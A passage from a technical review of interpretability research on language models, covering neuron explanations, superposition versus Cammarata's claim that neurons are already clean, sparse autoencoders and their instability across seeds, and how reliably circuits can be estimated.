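| | The | Titanic | sank | in | April | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | |
| Guess from "the Titanic" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Guess from "historical disasters" | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.53 |

The second explanation fits the strongest example but scores badly because it is too broad, which shows up only on the other tokens.

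A neuron's top examples can mislead when nobody tests the explanation drawn from them. If a neuron is active on a million tokens, its 20 strongest examples are 0.002% of them and may all come from one narrow use. The examples also depend on the text searched. A neuron that responds to both fish and legal citations will look like a fish neuron if the researcher searches only recipes. In gated models, a list of the highest activations also leaves out the negative ones.

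In an early test in 2023, Huang and colleagues checked whether the GPT-2 XL neurons that GPT-4 had explained were active on the text their explanations described and inactive on other text. They also intervened on the neurons to see whether this changed how the model used the concept. Even the highest-confidence explanations had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind the explanations implied.

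Some later systems write many candidate explanations and keep the one that scores best, while others allow a neuron several explanations. *NeuronScope* (2026) breaks a neuron's behaviour into small conditions that can each be proved wrong, groups similar conditions, and explains each group separately. For instance, a neuron might have one explanation for causation and another for prepositions.

Explanations based on a neuron's inputs can still miss what it contributes to the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the word "John" both on questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on questions about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron would have two unrelated meanings if judged only by its inputs, but it has the same effect on the output in both cases.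 An existing automated description of the neuron doesn't mention John.

### Why unrelated features might share a neuron

For several years, the leading explanation for neurons that respond to unrelated things was superposition, in which features outnumber neurons and share them. Elhage and colleagues showed how this can work by training a toy network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were rare, their directions formed a regular pentagon, with neighbours 72 degrees apart. To recover a feature, the network measures how far the stored vector points in that feature's direction, adds a constant, and replaces any negative result with zero.

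Suppose the constant is −0.31 and only feature 1 is present, with a strength of 1. The measurements for the five features are the cosines of the angles between their directions and that of feature 1:

1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31

After the last two steps, feature 1 has a value of 0.69 and the others have a value of 0. The network has recovered the right feature, but its value is slightly too low.

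Now suppose features 1 and 3 are both present. Their directions are 144 degrees apart and largely cancel, so the measurements are

0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5, −0.5

Only feature 2, with a value of 0.31, is left after the last two steps. The network has missed both features that are present and detected one that is absent. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes the same kind of error with words: if "dog" and "heart" are active together, the network may read them as "apple".

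Whether sharing is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. If each of the five features is present on half of all inputs, independently of the others, two or more occur together on 81% of inputs. If each is present on 1% of inputs, this falls to about 0.1%, so the network gains three extra features and only rarely makes an error.

If this is why neurons have several meanings, the meanings should have nothing in common except that they seldom occur together. Many other combinations would have worked about as well, so we would learn little about the network from knowing which meanings share a neuron. Smaller networks should also combine more unrelated meanings in each neuron, because they have fewer neurons. Directions would be the natural units to study, which is why researchers turned to sparse autoencoders.

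Some early results on language models were consistent with this account. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) extracted interpretable features from a small one-layer transformer whose median neuron scored 0 on their 14-point interpretability scale. But the toy network only shows that superposition is possible. Its two dimensions have no nonlinearity, so they aren't neurons in the strict sense, and its features are unrelated by design. Features in real text are related in many ways, and a network might group them for that reason instead.

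### Cammarata's alternative

Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026) that the field, including himself, had misread the evidence for superposition, though he calls the essay a working hypothesis. He works for Goodfire, which sells interpretability and so benefits if people believe that models can be understood. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* puts Goodfire's February valuation at $1.25 billion.

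Cammarata's explanation is recursive generalisation, in which a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect related things too as the network trains. He describes a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training could easily conclude that it combined a spelling pattern with an unrelated phrase.

His best-known example comes from InceptionV1, an image-recognition model from 2014. In 2020, he and several colleagues presented one of its neurons, which responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, as a mixture of unrelated concepts. He now thinks it detects a V shape that both share. Any two objects have something in common, so this explanation needs support from other images. It has some support, because the neuron also responds to fox faces, V-shaped flames and the corner of a pool table, while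 round shapes inhibit it. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as the underlying feature.

His training experiments are stronger evidence than any single neuron. He trained improved versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. He reports that neurons in the small networks covered broader categories, whereas superposition would predict that they combine more unrelated things. For example, one neuron might respond to many kinds of car, while a larger network had a separate neuron for each kind. In the original model, he had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer. After he changed the architecture but kept the size and training data the same, he judged 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to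 interpret. If his judgements are sound, a shortage of neurons can't have been the main reason the original layer was hard to interpret. These are image models, and language models may differ.

For language models, the essay relies more on examples and preliminary counts. *I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, quotes the case of a neuron that responded mostly to "pr" but also to apparently random strings in web addresses. Cammarata decoded the strings and found that they contained "pr" words too.

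### What the percentages count

Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Gated neurons can be strongly active with either sign, so each has two poles, which he counts separately. A neuron that activates positively on French and negatively on cooking counts as two poles with one job each, even though the neuron has two jobs.

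Counting poles instead of neurons raises the percentage that have one job. If 90% of poles have one job and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81% of neurons have one job at each pole, and even those may have two different jobs in total.

The choice between neurons and poles makes little difference for GPT-2 XL, whose activations hardly go below zero. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata examined 500 randomly chosen neurons from the model with modern AI tools and found that about 70% have one main meaning. The margin of error from sampling is only about 4 percentage points, so the reliability of the result depends mainly on how he decided whether a neuron has one meaning.

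These figures aren't directly comparable with the 1.7% of GPT-2 XL neurons that the OpenAI project found interpretable in 2023. As thezvi points out, the rise from 1.7% to 90% isn't a like-for-like comparison. The first figure is for neurons in GPT-2 XL, and the second is for poles in a much larger and newer model. The 1.7% and 70% figures are both for GPT-2 XL, but the criteria differ. In 2023, a neuron counted as interpretable only if the activations predicted from an automatically written explanation had a correlation of more than 0.7 with its real activations. The 2026 criterion was that its activations seemed to share a main meaning. The imaginary Titanic neuron above has one meaning whichever explanation GPT-4 writes for it, but it would have passed the 2023 test with the first explanation and failed with the second.

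Cammarata says the percentages depend on what counts as a weak activation and what counts as "one thing". For example, a real Titanic neuron also activates weakly on stories about other voyages and technologies such as steam engines. Counting only strong activations, he estimates that closer to 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures, though his samples are fairly small.

### Testing the claim on one model

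A more technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed on 10 November. It tested neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, where each "expert" is one of a layer's MLP blocks. Cammarata is a co-author, so the study tests his claim more fully but not independently.

They first tested how much the model depends on weak activations by setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero for each token. The model's loss rose by 2.9%. If the loss started at 2, it rose by 0.058, which increases perplexity by about 6%. Because they removed all the weak activations together, the test also covers any combined effect these might have. But the loss is an average, so the same rise could come from slightly worse predictions everywhere or much worse predictions on a few tokens. If the whole rise fell on 1% of tokens, the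 right token's probability there would drop by a factor of about 330.

Next, they asked how many roles each neuron has. They traced which earlier components activated a neuron and which later ones used its output, then grouped the occasions when these patterns were similar, calling each group a mode. Most neurons had a single mode or one with far more causal importance than the rest, though some were genuinely polysemantic. Counting modes is a better criterion than judging whether the examples seem related, because it depends on what the model does with the neuron.

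They then had AI agents run experiments on each neuron and write a description of it, which they tested in three ways:

- **Detection.** Using only the description, a language model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- **Simulation.** They ablated the neuron and replaced its strong activations with values guessed from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that it was possible to undo.
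- **Writing new text.** The descriptions were good enough to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The detection figure is less impressive than it looks, because random text is an easy comparison. A description such as "medical text" would distinguish passages that activate a neuron for one drug from random web pages, but not from pages about other drugs. Accuracy is also a poor measure for rare events. If a neuron is active in 1% of passages, and the language model is right 95% of the time on both active and inactive passages, only about 16% of the passages it flags will activate the neuron. The simulation test is harder because it requires predicting the correct activation at each token, but it covers only the neuron's strong activations.

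### Do the results hold in other models?

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the first of these tests on 23 open models. The study fixed the allowed rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token. In all four families of dense models (those without separate experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number of neurons needed went up.

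| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

A low percentage can therefore still mean a very large group. These numbers are consistent with the circuits of about 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found for subject-verb agreement. Those circuits only have to preserve the choice between two verb forms, which is much easier than keeping the whole next-token distribution nearly intact.

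The 7.8% figure for the activations that Tigges and colleagues kept also excludes their model's "shared expert", a block that processes every token and that they left untouched. With that block's neurons included, inneratom-ai calculates that the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together would reduce this to 12% for the same rise in loss.

Expert neurons may also look selective partly because of how these models sort tokens. If an expert receives only a few kinds of token, its neurons will look selective whatever they compute. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when inneratom-ai sorted the tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm instead. The study didn't run this check on the Qwen model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token, so the result may not hold there. It also didn't test the estimate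 that 90% of poles have one main job.

Shone and Dunlap, of the AI company Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. This is evidence that neurons don't mix concepts arbitrarily in their outputs, and it doesn't depend on finding a theme in the inputs. But the "John" neuron shows that the same output can be useful in unrelated contexts.

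Shone and Dunlap (2026) also tested whether neurons are useful in practice. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they chose neurons to detect harmful text without training anything on labelled examples. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually not as well as trained classifiers. This is a respectable result for neurons that weren't trained for the task, but weaker than one might expect if reading neurons were enough to understand a model.

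### How loose is "one meaning"?

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called Cammarata's work interesting but objected that it defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, IBTimes UK reports. Several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. People can disagree about whether "Iy" and "do it yourself" are one meaning, because the second grew out of the first, or two, because a description of one wouldn't predict the other.

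Cammarata replies to this kind of objection in the essay that why things share a neuron matters much more than how many there are. He is right as far as the dispute over superposition goes, since that hypothesis predicts arbitrary combinations and a chain of related meanings isn't arbitrary. But his reply doesn't help someone trying to predict when the neuron will be active, because they need to know all of those meanings. The modes that Tigges and colleagues identify are a better answer to Nanda's objection, but they come from one model and depend on how similar two patterns must be to count as the same mode.

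A blind comparison would help test whether a neuron's different meanings share "one main job". Raters could see pairs of meanings, some from the same neuron and some from different neurons, without knowing which were which. If they judged both kinds of pair equally related, readers would probably be supplying the "one main job" themselves.

Other critics doubt how much can be concluded even if the neurons are readable. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University, a co-author of the 2023 warning by Huang and colleagues, considers the essay little more than a hunch. The summary also cites Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who estimates that less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals is understood.

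The choice of text also matters. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that an explanation is most useful if it predicts what a model will do in unfamiliar situations. It proposes testing the descriptions on nonsense, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt itself. A neuron that looks simple on ordinary web pages might have another role in such text, and that role could be too rare to appear among the examples.

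### From readable neurons to groups

Nanda's other objection applies directly to groups of neurons. He argues that even if researchers understand some of what a neuron does, they can't easily guarantee that they understand all of it. In his deliberately odd example, the neuron for pointed objects, when active together with a neuron for socks, could be part of a plan to take over the world. Accurate descriptions of both neurons would not reveal this.

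The exclusive-or example has the same structure. Suppose neuron A responds to French, neuron B responds to quotations, and a later neuron responds when exactly one of them is active. The labels "French" and "quotation" are correct but don't reveal the later neuron's rule. To find it, a researcher needs to examine the connections to that neuron or run an experiment that changes A and B together. Similarly, many of the 28 neurons in the addition circuit respond to recognisable conditions, such as a starting hour that is a multiple of five, but the answer depends on how their output vectors add up.

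Labels also don't show how much each neuron matters. All six neurons in the "an" group favour words that start with a vowel, but that description doesn't show that the one in layer 14 is dominant, or that the group still works if any one of the six is removed.

A group of neurons is easier to study when researchers can tell what its neurons represent. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact. A researcher who can identify these concepts has a good idea of what the group is about and which combinations of neurons to test first.

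## Groups expressed as learned features

The features that sparse autoencoders learn are also groups of neurons. Each feature combines many neurons with different weights.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes in a vector of activations x and tries to output the same vector using only a few features. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, an encoder computes how active each feature is, and a decoder rebuilds the vector:

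fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_F d_F

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector eᵢ is feature i's row in the encoder, and dᵢ, which has length 1, is its column in the decoder. The constants b and cᵢ are also learned. Training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_F)

where the first term penalises inaccurate copies and the second penalises activity, which pushes most features to zero on any given token.

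Bricken and colleagues' transformer has 512 neurons, and the SAE they studied most closely has 4,096 features. Each decoder column therefore has 512 numbers, one per neuron. The made-up example below is smaller, with four neurons, two features and b = 0.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder column of feature 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Decoder column of feature 2 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.8 | 0 |
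| Rebuilt activations when f₁ = 2 and f₂ = 1 | 1.6 | 1.8 | −0.8 | 0 |

Feature 1 groups neurons 1 and 2. Feature 2 groups neurons 2 and 3, and neuron 3's activation falls as the feature becomes more active. Each feature's encoder row is a separate list of weights that determines when the feature is active, and it can differ from the decoder column.

The entries in an SAE's decoder column correspond to neurons only if the SAE was trained on neuron activations. Many widely used SAEs are trained on the residual stream or the MLP's output instead, so their features are directions that neurons may write to. To identify a group of neurons from such a direction, a researcher has to compare it with the neurons' output weights, as Feucht and colleagues did for addition.

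The penalty also makes features look weaker than they are. If a feature at strength 2 gives the best copy and λ is 0.4, the loss is lowest at strength 1.8. TopK SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k most active features for each token.

### Transcoders and the error term

A transcoder has the same structure as an SAE, but it imitates an MLP's computation by predicting the layer's output from its input, whereas an SAE reconstructs activations. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Because a transcoder replaces the neurons, it may compute the right output differently than they do.

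SAEs and transcoders leave an error, the difference between the real vector and the rebuilt one. Researchers often add this error back so that the model behaves normally until they change a feature. If they then ablate every feature in a group and the model's answer doesn't change, the answer may depend on the error.

### Features that split and features with holes

Larger dictionaries often divide a feature into more specific ones. Researchers call this feature splitting. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found that an SAE for Gemma 2 2B had one feature for tokens starting with lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with capital "L". This split does little harm, since both features are easy to recognise.

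Absorption is harder to notice. In another SAE for the same model, one feature seemed to detect words starting with S, but it was inactive on "short", where a feature specific to that word was active instead. The "short" feature's direction was about a fifth as well aligned with "starts with S" as the main feature's, but it was about five times as active, so it supplied a similar amount of that information. When the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from its direction, ablating the feature no longer significantly affected the model's ability to name the first letter.

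The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "short" as two directions of length 1 at right angles. With a feature for each, the word "short" needs both at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing along their sum reconstructs the activation equally well at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. The SAE therefore reduces its penalty by merging the two on this word and switching the general feature off.

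Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and changing the SAE's size or sparsity didn't eliminate it. A researcher who ablated the "starts with S" feature on "short" would see no effect and could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the first letter.

### Modules for countries and capitals

A feature usually belongs to one layer, so a group that spans layers needs several. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, built such groups from features that are active together. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B and existing SAEs that have 16,384 features for the residual stream at each layer. Their procedure needs only a handful of prompts:

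1. Run a prompt and, in each layer, keep every feature that is among the five most active at any token.
2. Link two features in adjacent layers if their activations across the prompt's tokens have a correlation above 0.9.
3. Discard features that are active on more than 1% of tokens in a large body of text, along with any that have no links left.
4. Treat each connected set of remaining features as a module.

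The prompts asked for facts about countries, translations of words, or changes to verbs, such as the past tense. Each combines a concept (China) with a relation (capital city). Usually only two or three modules per prompt had a large effect on the output. Ablating the China module changed the top answer to a question about China's capital from "Beijing" (97% probability) to "Madrid" (39%). Warsaw and Rome came next, so the model was still naming capitals, but not China's. Ablating the capitals module instead made "the" the top answer (12%) and left "Beijing" with 6%.

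The researchers then tried to replace one module with another. They ablated the China module, amplified the Nigeria module, and counted the swap as a success if the model answered as though the question were about Nigeria. They did the same for relations, and for a concept and a relation together.

| Task | New concept | New relation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Word translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
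| Verb changes | 48% | 23% | 19% |

These tests used prompts worded differently from those that produced the modules, so the modules aren't tied to one phrasing. With verbs, changing only the relation never made the model switch to a synonym, an antonym or the past tense.

The links between features may be weaker evidence of cooperation than the word "module" suggests. Two features that are active only at the same single token of a prompt have a correlation of exactly 1, whatever they represent. Many features in the China module may therefore be connected only because they are active on the word "China". Deng and colleagues report that concept modules tend to begin in the first layer, which is consistent with this explanation.

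The causal results don't depend on how the links arose, but they have other limits. For country facts, the researchers chose modules partly by whether ablating them changed the answer in a fitting way, so examples like Madrid are partly a product of that selection. During these tests, they also replaced each layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction without adding back the error, so they were manipulating a slightly degraded version of Gemma.

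### Checking features against a known mechanism

The best way to check features is to test them on a task whose mechanism researchers already know from other methods. One such task is completing "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien found MLP neurons in GPT-2 Small that together promote years after the one in the prompt and suppress earlier ones.

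Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applied circuit tracing to this task. Circuit tracing, which Ameisen and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a cross-layer transcoder to draw a graph of how features affect one another and the output on one prompt. Goodfire trained a transcoder with 589,824 features, of which about 79 were active at a time. Its token accuracy was 59%, which probably means that GPT-2 with all its MLPs replaced made the same top prediction as the original on 59% of tokens.

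The team selected features using the 1711 prompt and measured how each affected the logit of every possible answer as the starting year varied. Many of the most influential features promoted larger numbers. The top feature for the answer "18" was most active on later years in passages full of dates, including one in Roman numerals.

But the match with the known neurons was partial. The neurons adjust to the starting year, while this feature favours years above 60 almost regardless of it, so it promotes 62 even when the war began in 1790. Another feature contributes only when the starting year is exactly 11, and a third, ranked 14th in influence, promotes *small* numbers. Some features had no clear counterpart among the neurons, such as one that promotes even numbers after odd ones and is also active on the "and" in "pros and cons".

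The pressure towards sparsity may explain why the features are narrow. A dictionary with hundreds of thousands of features can reproduce "greater than" as a lookup table, with separate features for different ranges of years, even if the neurons follow a more general rule. Goodfire suggests two simpler explanations. Selecting features on a single prompt may have let in distracting ones, and measuring each feature's contribution in isolation ignores how features combine. Repeating the selection over many starting years would test the first explanation.

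### The same data with a different seed

If features are real parts of a model, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, kept the language model, the data and the order of the data the same, and changed only the seed that sets an SAE's starting weights.

Features have no fixed order, so the researchers first had to pair them up. Suppose features A1 and A2 from one SAE have these cosine similarities with B1 and B2 from another:

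| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.30 |

Both A1 and A2 are closest to B1. If each feature can have only one partner, pairing A1 with B1 and A2 with B2 gives a total of 1.20, while pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives 1.65, so the second pairing is better. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing for thousands of features. Paulo and Belrose ran it on the encoder rows and again on the decoder columns, and counted a feature as shared only if both runs gave it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses nearly the same criterion.

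A cosine of 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees, is well above what chance would produce in a space of 768 dimensions. The closest of 32,768 random directions to a given direction would typically have a cosine of only about 0.15 with it.

By this measure, two SAEs with 32,768 features for an MLP in Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features for an MLP in Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Larger dictionaries and more active features per token reduced the overlap, and longer training increased it. On GPT-2, SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs did.

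Training more SAEs reduced the share of features without a counterpart only slowly. With nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. These unshared features were harder to explain on average, but some had very good explanations. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in another SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. A researcher who trains only one SAE will therefore miss some interpretable features.

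#### Different features, same subspace

A feature can fail to reappear because the new SAE describes the same region of activity with different directions. Suppose one SAE learns three features along the axes of a three-dimensional space, and another learns

(2, −1, 2)/3, (2, 2, −1)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3

These are also at right angles to each other and span the same space. But the highest cosine between a feature in one set and a feature in the other is 2/3, so no feature in one set matches a feature in the other at a threshold of 0.7.

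In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in 96 TopK SAEs trained on layer 7 of GPT-2's residual stream, comparing only decoder directions. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%. Unstable features mostly responded to surface details such as word fragments. Masking them harmed the model's predictions much less than masking stable features, even when the researchers masked four times as many unstable features to allow for their lower activity.

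The unstable features from one SAE spanned a subspace that also fitted the unstable features from another SAE well. This suggests that the seed often determines which directions the SAE picks within a subspace, while the subspace stays much the same. However, the subspace's effective size is about 60% of the available dimensions. Even a random subspace of that size would contain, on average, 60% of any vector's squared length, so a fair amount of agreement is expected by chance.

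The researchers also built artificial data in which 20 of 100 known features lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that features can be unstable for this reason, although, as Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

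#### Pointing the same way and acting the same way

Matched features can still do different things, because two features with the same decoder direction may be active on different tokens. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether matched features have the same effect in models that process images. Li ablated a feature, separately ablated its match from another seed's SAE, and compared the two changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the change from ablating the original feature.

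Depending on the model, layer and dictionary size, 12% to 70% of matched pairs passed. When Li shuffled the matches, none did. In another check, Li kept every decoder direction and swapped the encoder rows among features. The decoder directions in every pair still had a cosine of exactly 1, but no pairs passed. A count of matching directions therefore probably overstates how many features are interchangeable, though nobody has yet shown what the range would be for language models.

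### Features from a network that has learned nothing

Another test is to train SAEs on a model with random weights. Such a model has learned nothing, so a good measure of SAE quality should give its SAEs much lower scores than those of a trained model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tried this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. In some versions they replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, and in another they used the model as it was before training.

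Each explanation was scored by how well a language model could use it to tell which highlighted tokens really activate the feature. In many settings, especially in larger models, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones. The SAEs often copied the activations of both kinds of network with similar accuracy, too.

A likely reason is that a random network still gives each word a consistent vector. A feature that responds only to "Paris" is easy to explain, even if the network does nothing useful with the word. As a check, Heap and colleagues gave a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's vector, and the explanation scores fell to near chance.

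One measure, token entropy, did separate trained from random networks. It is low if a feature responds to only one or a few different tokens and higher if it responds to many. In trained models it rose in later layers, as we would expect if features there were more abstract. In random models it tended to be lower and did not rise in this way.

Repeatability also distinguishes trained models from randomly initialised ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply, although the explanations could still score well. A claim about a feature therefore needs both a good explanation and a high reappearance rate. The same concern applies to explanations of ordinary neurons. For example, Tigges and colleagues' 95% detection accuracy would be more informative alongside the figure for a randomly initialised model.

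### Do features make better probes?

If SAE features correspond to the concepts a model uses, a probe trained on a few of them should be a good classifier. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* compares such probes with probes on raw residual stream activations, mainly in Gemma 2 9B, on 113 yes-or-no tasks. The SAE computes its features from the activations, so they can't add information, but they may present it in a more convenient form, which should help most when data is scarce or noisy.

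To imitate how someone would choose a method in practice, the researchers picked the probe that did best on validation data for each task, then scored it on separate test data. They did this once with SAE probes among the options and once without. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe did best on validation data in 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. Including them also brought no meaningful gain when there were few examples or one class was rare. With deliberately wrong labels, which make validation data unreliable, the researchers compared the methods directly, and ordinary logistic regression again did better on average.

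SAE probes also often generalised worse to unfamiliar text. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 after the researchers translated the text into French, so it tracked the English phrase even if its label suggested something broader.

An earlier report found a small advantage for SAE probes that combine information from every token, and the new study shows how a weak baseline could produce such an advantage. SAE probes that used only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of tasks. The share rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use all the tokens but the baselines used only the last one. It fell to 8.7% after the researchers gave the baselines a good way to use all the tokens.

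The features did help the researchers notice problems in the data. A feature that responded to ungrammatical sentences led them to discover incorrect labels in a well-known grammar dataset, though logistic regression on the activations could find such errors too. The study doesn't rule out other uses for SAEs. The researchers point out that even a model's true features might give a probe only a small advantage.

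### Fidelity against repeatability

A researcher who wants features that recur can choose a different type of SAE, though it will usually be less accurate. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types on the same layer of GPT-2, all with 16,384 features. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces.

| Type of SAE | Features active per token | Explained variance | Stable features | Unstable features |
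|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| HierarchicalTopK (one SAE trained at several values of k) | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

With about 60 features active, the ReLU SAE is far more repeatable than TopK but leaves 16.7% of the variance unexplained, compared with 10.8% for TopK. JumpReLU partly avoids this trade-off. It matches the most accurate TopK SAE and has more stable features, but it uses more of them per token. Even after 10 billion tokens of training, about 8% of TopK's features were still unstable.

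Ordinary neurons reproduce the model exactly and don't change when a researcher reruns the analysis with another seed. Arora and colleagues' neuron circuits for subject-verb agreement were about as small as circuits of SAE features, so compactness is no longer a strong reason to prefer a dictionary. A dictionary still lets researchers treat a pattern across many neurons as one unit, with a weight for each neuron, and a neuron can belong to any number of patterns. It also produces candidate patterns without labels or a chosen task.

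Training several SAEs can make the result more reliable. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of many SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new SAE from the features that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. But pooling probably won't remove absorption, such as the merging of "starts with S" into "short". The training loss rewards this merging, so SAEs trained with different seeds may all have the same flaw.

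## Repeating an analysis on the same model

Retraining a sparse autoencoder with a new seed changes many of its features. A search that ranks a model's own neurons or attention heads requires no retraining, but a second team running it on the same model would still have to make many choices of its own, and each one can change which components the search finds.

### What a second team could do differently

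In the Ben-and-Anna task from the RelP study, the model has to name the person who receives the ball. Researchers often use this task to test methods for finding circuits.

| Choice | Two defensible options |
|---|---|
| Prompts | mention Ben first, or mention Anna first |
| Corrupted input | swap the two names, or use other names |
| Form of ablation | use an average activation, or the value from the corrupted input |
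| Output measure | the logit difference between the names, or the KL divergence |
| Size cut-off | keep 200 connections, or 2,000 |
| Unit of analysis | attention heads, or single neurons |
| Data-sampling seed | draw one set of 100 prompts, or another |

Changing the size cut-off alone can change how large a group appears. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) looked for attention heads in Pythia 1B that help continue a repeated sequence. A strict cut-off gave 3 heads, a looser one gave 6, and the loosest gave 11. Removing the 3 heads cut the model's accuracy from 4.05% to 0.25%, and removing all 11 cut it to zero. Any of the three sets could reasonably be called the circuit. In the 46-task study by Han and colleagues, changing the cut-off also changed how separate the groups appeared.

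### A circuit as an estimate

Researchers usually publish a circuit as a single list of components. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat the list as an estimate from a sample, like the result of an opinion poll. For a component e, the quantity to estimate is

μ(e) = average of S(e, x, x′) over all suitable prompts x and corrupted prompts x′

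where S is the change in the output measure when e takes the value it would have on x′. Nobody can average over every suitable prompt, so researchers average over a sample and keep the components that score above a cut-off.

Small errors in the estimated effects can change which components make the cut-off. Suppose two components have true average effects of 1.05 and 0.95, their effects vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 1, and the list has room for only one of them. With 100 prompts, each estimated average has a standard error of 0.1. If the two errors are independent, the weaker component ranks higher about 24% of the time. With 2,500 prompts, this almost never happens.

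Méloux and colleagues studied edges, the connections through which one head or MLP feeds into a later one. As with neurons, measuring every edge's effect exactly is slow, so researchers usually use approximations such as EAP-IG, which applies integrated gradients to edges.

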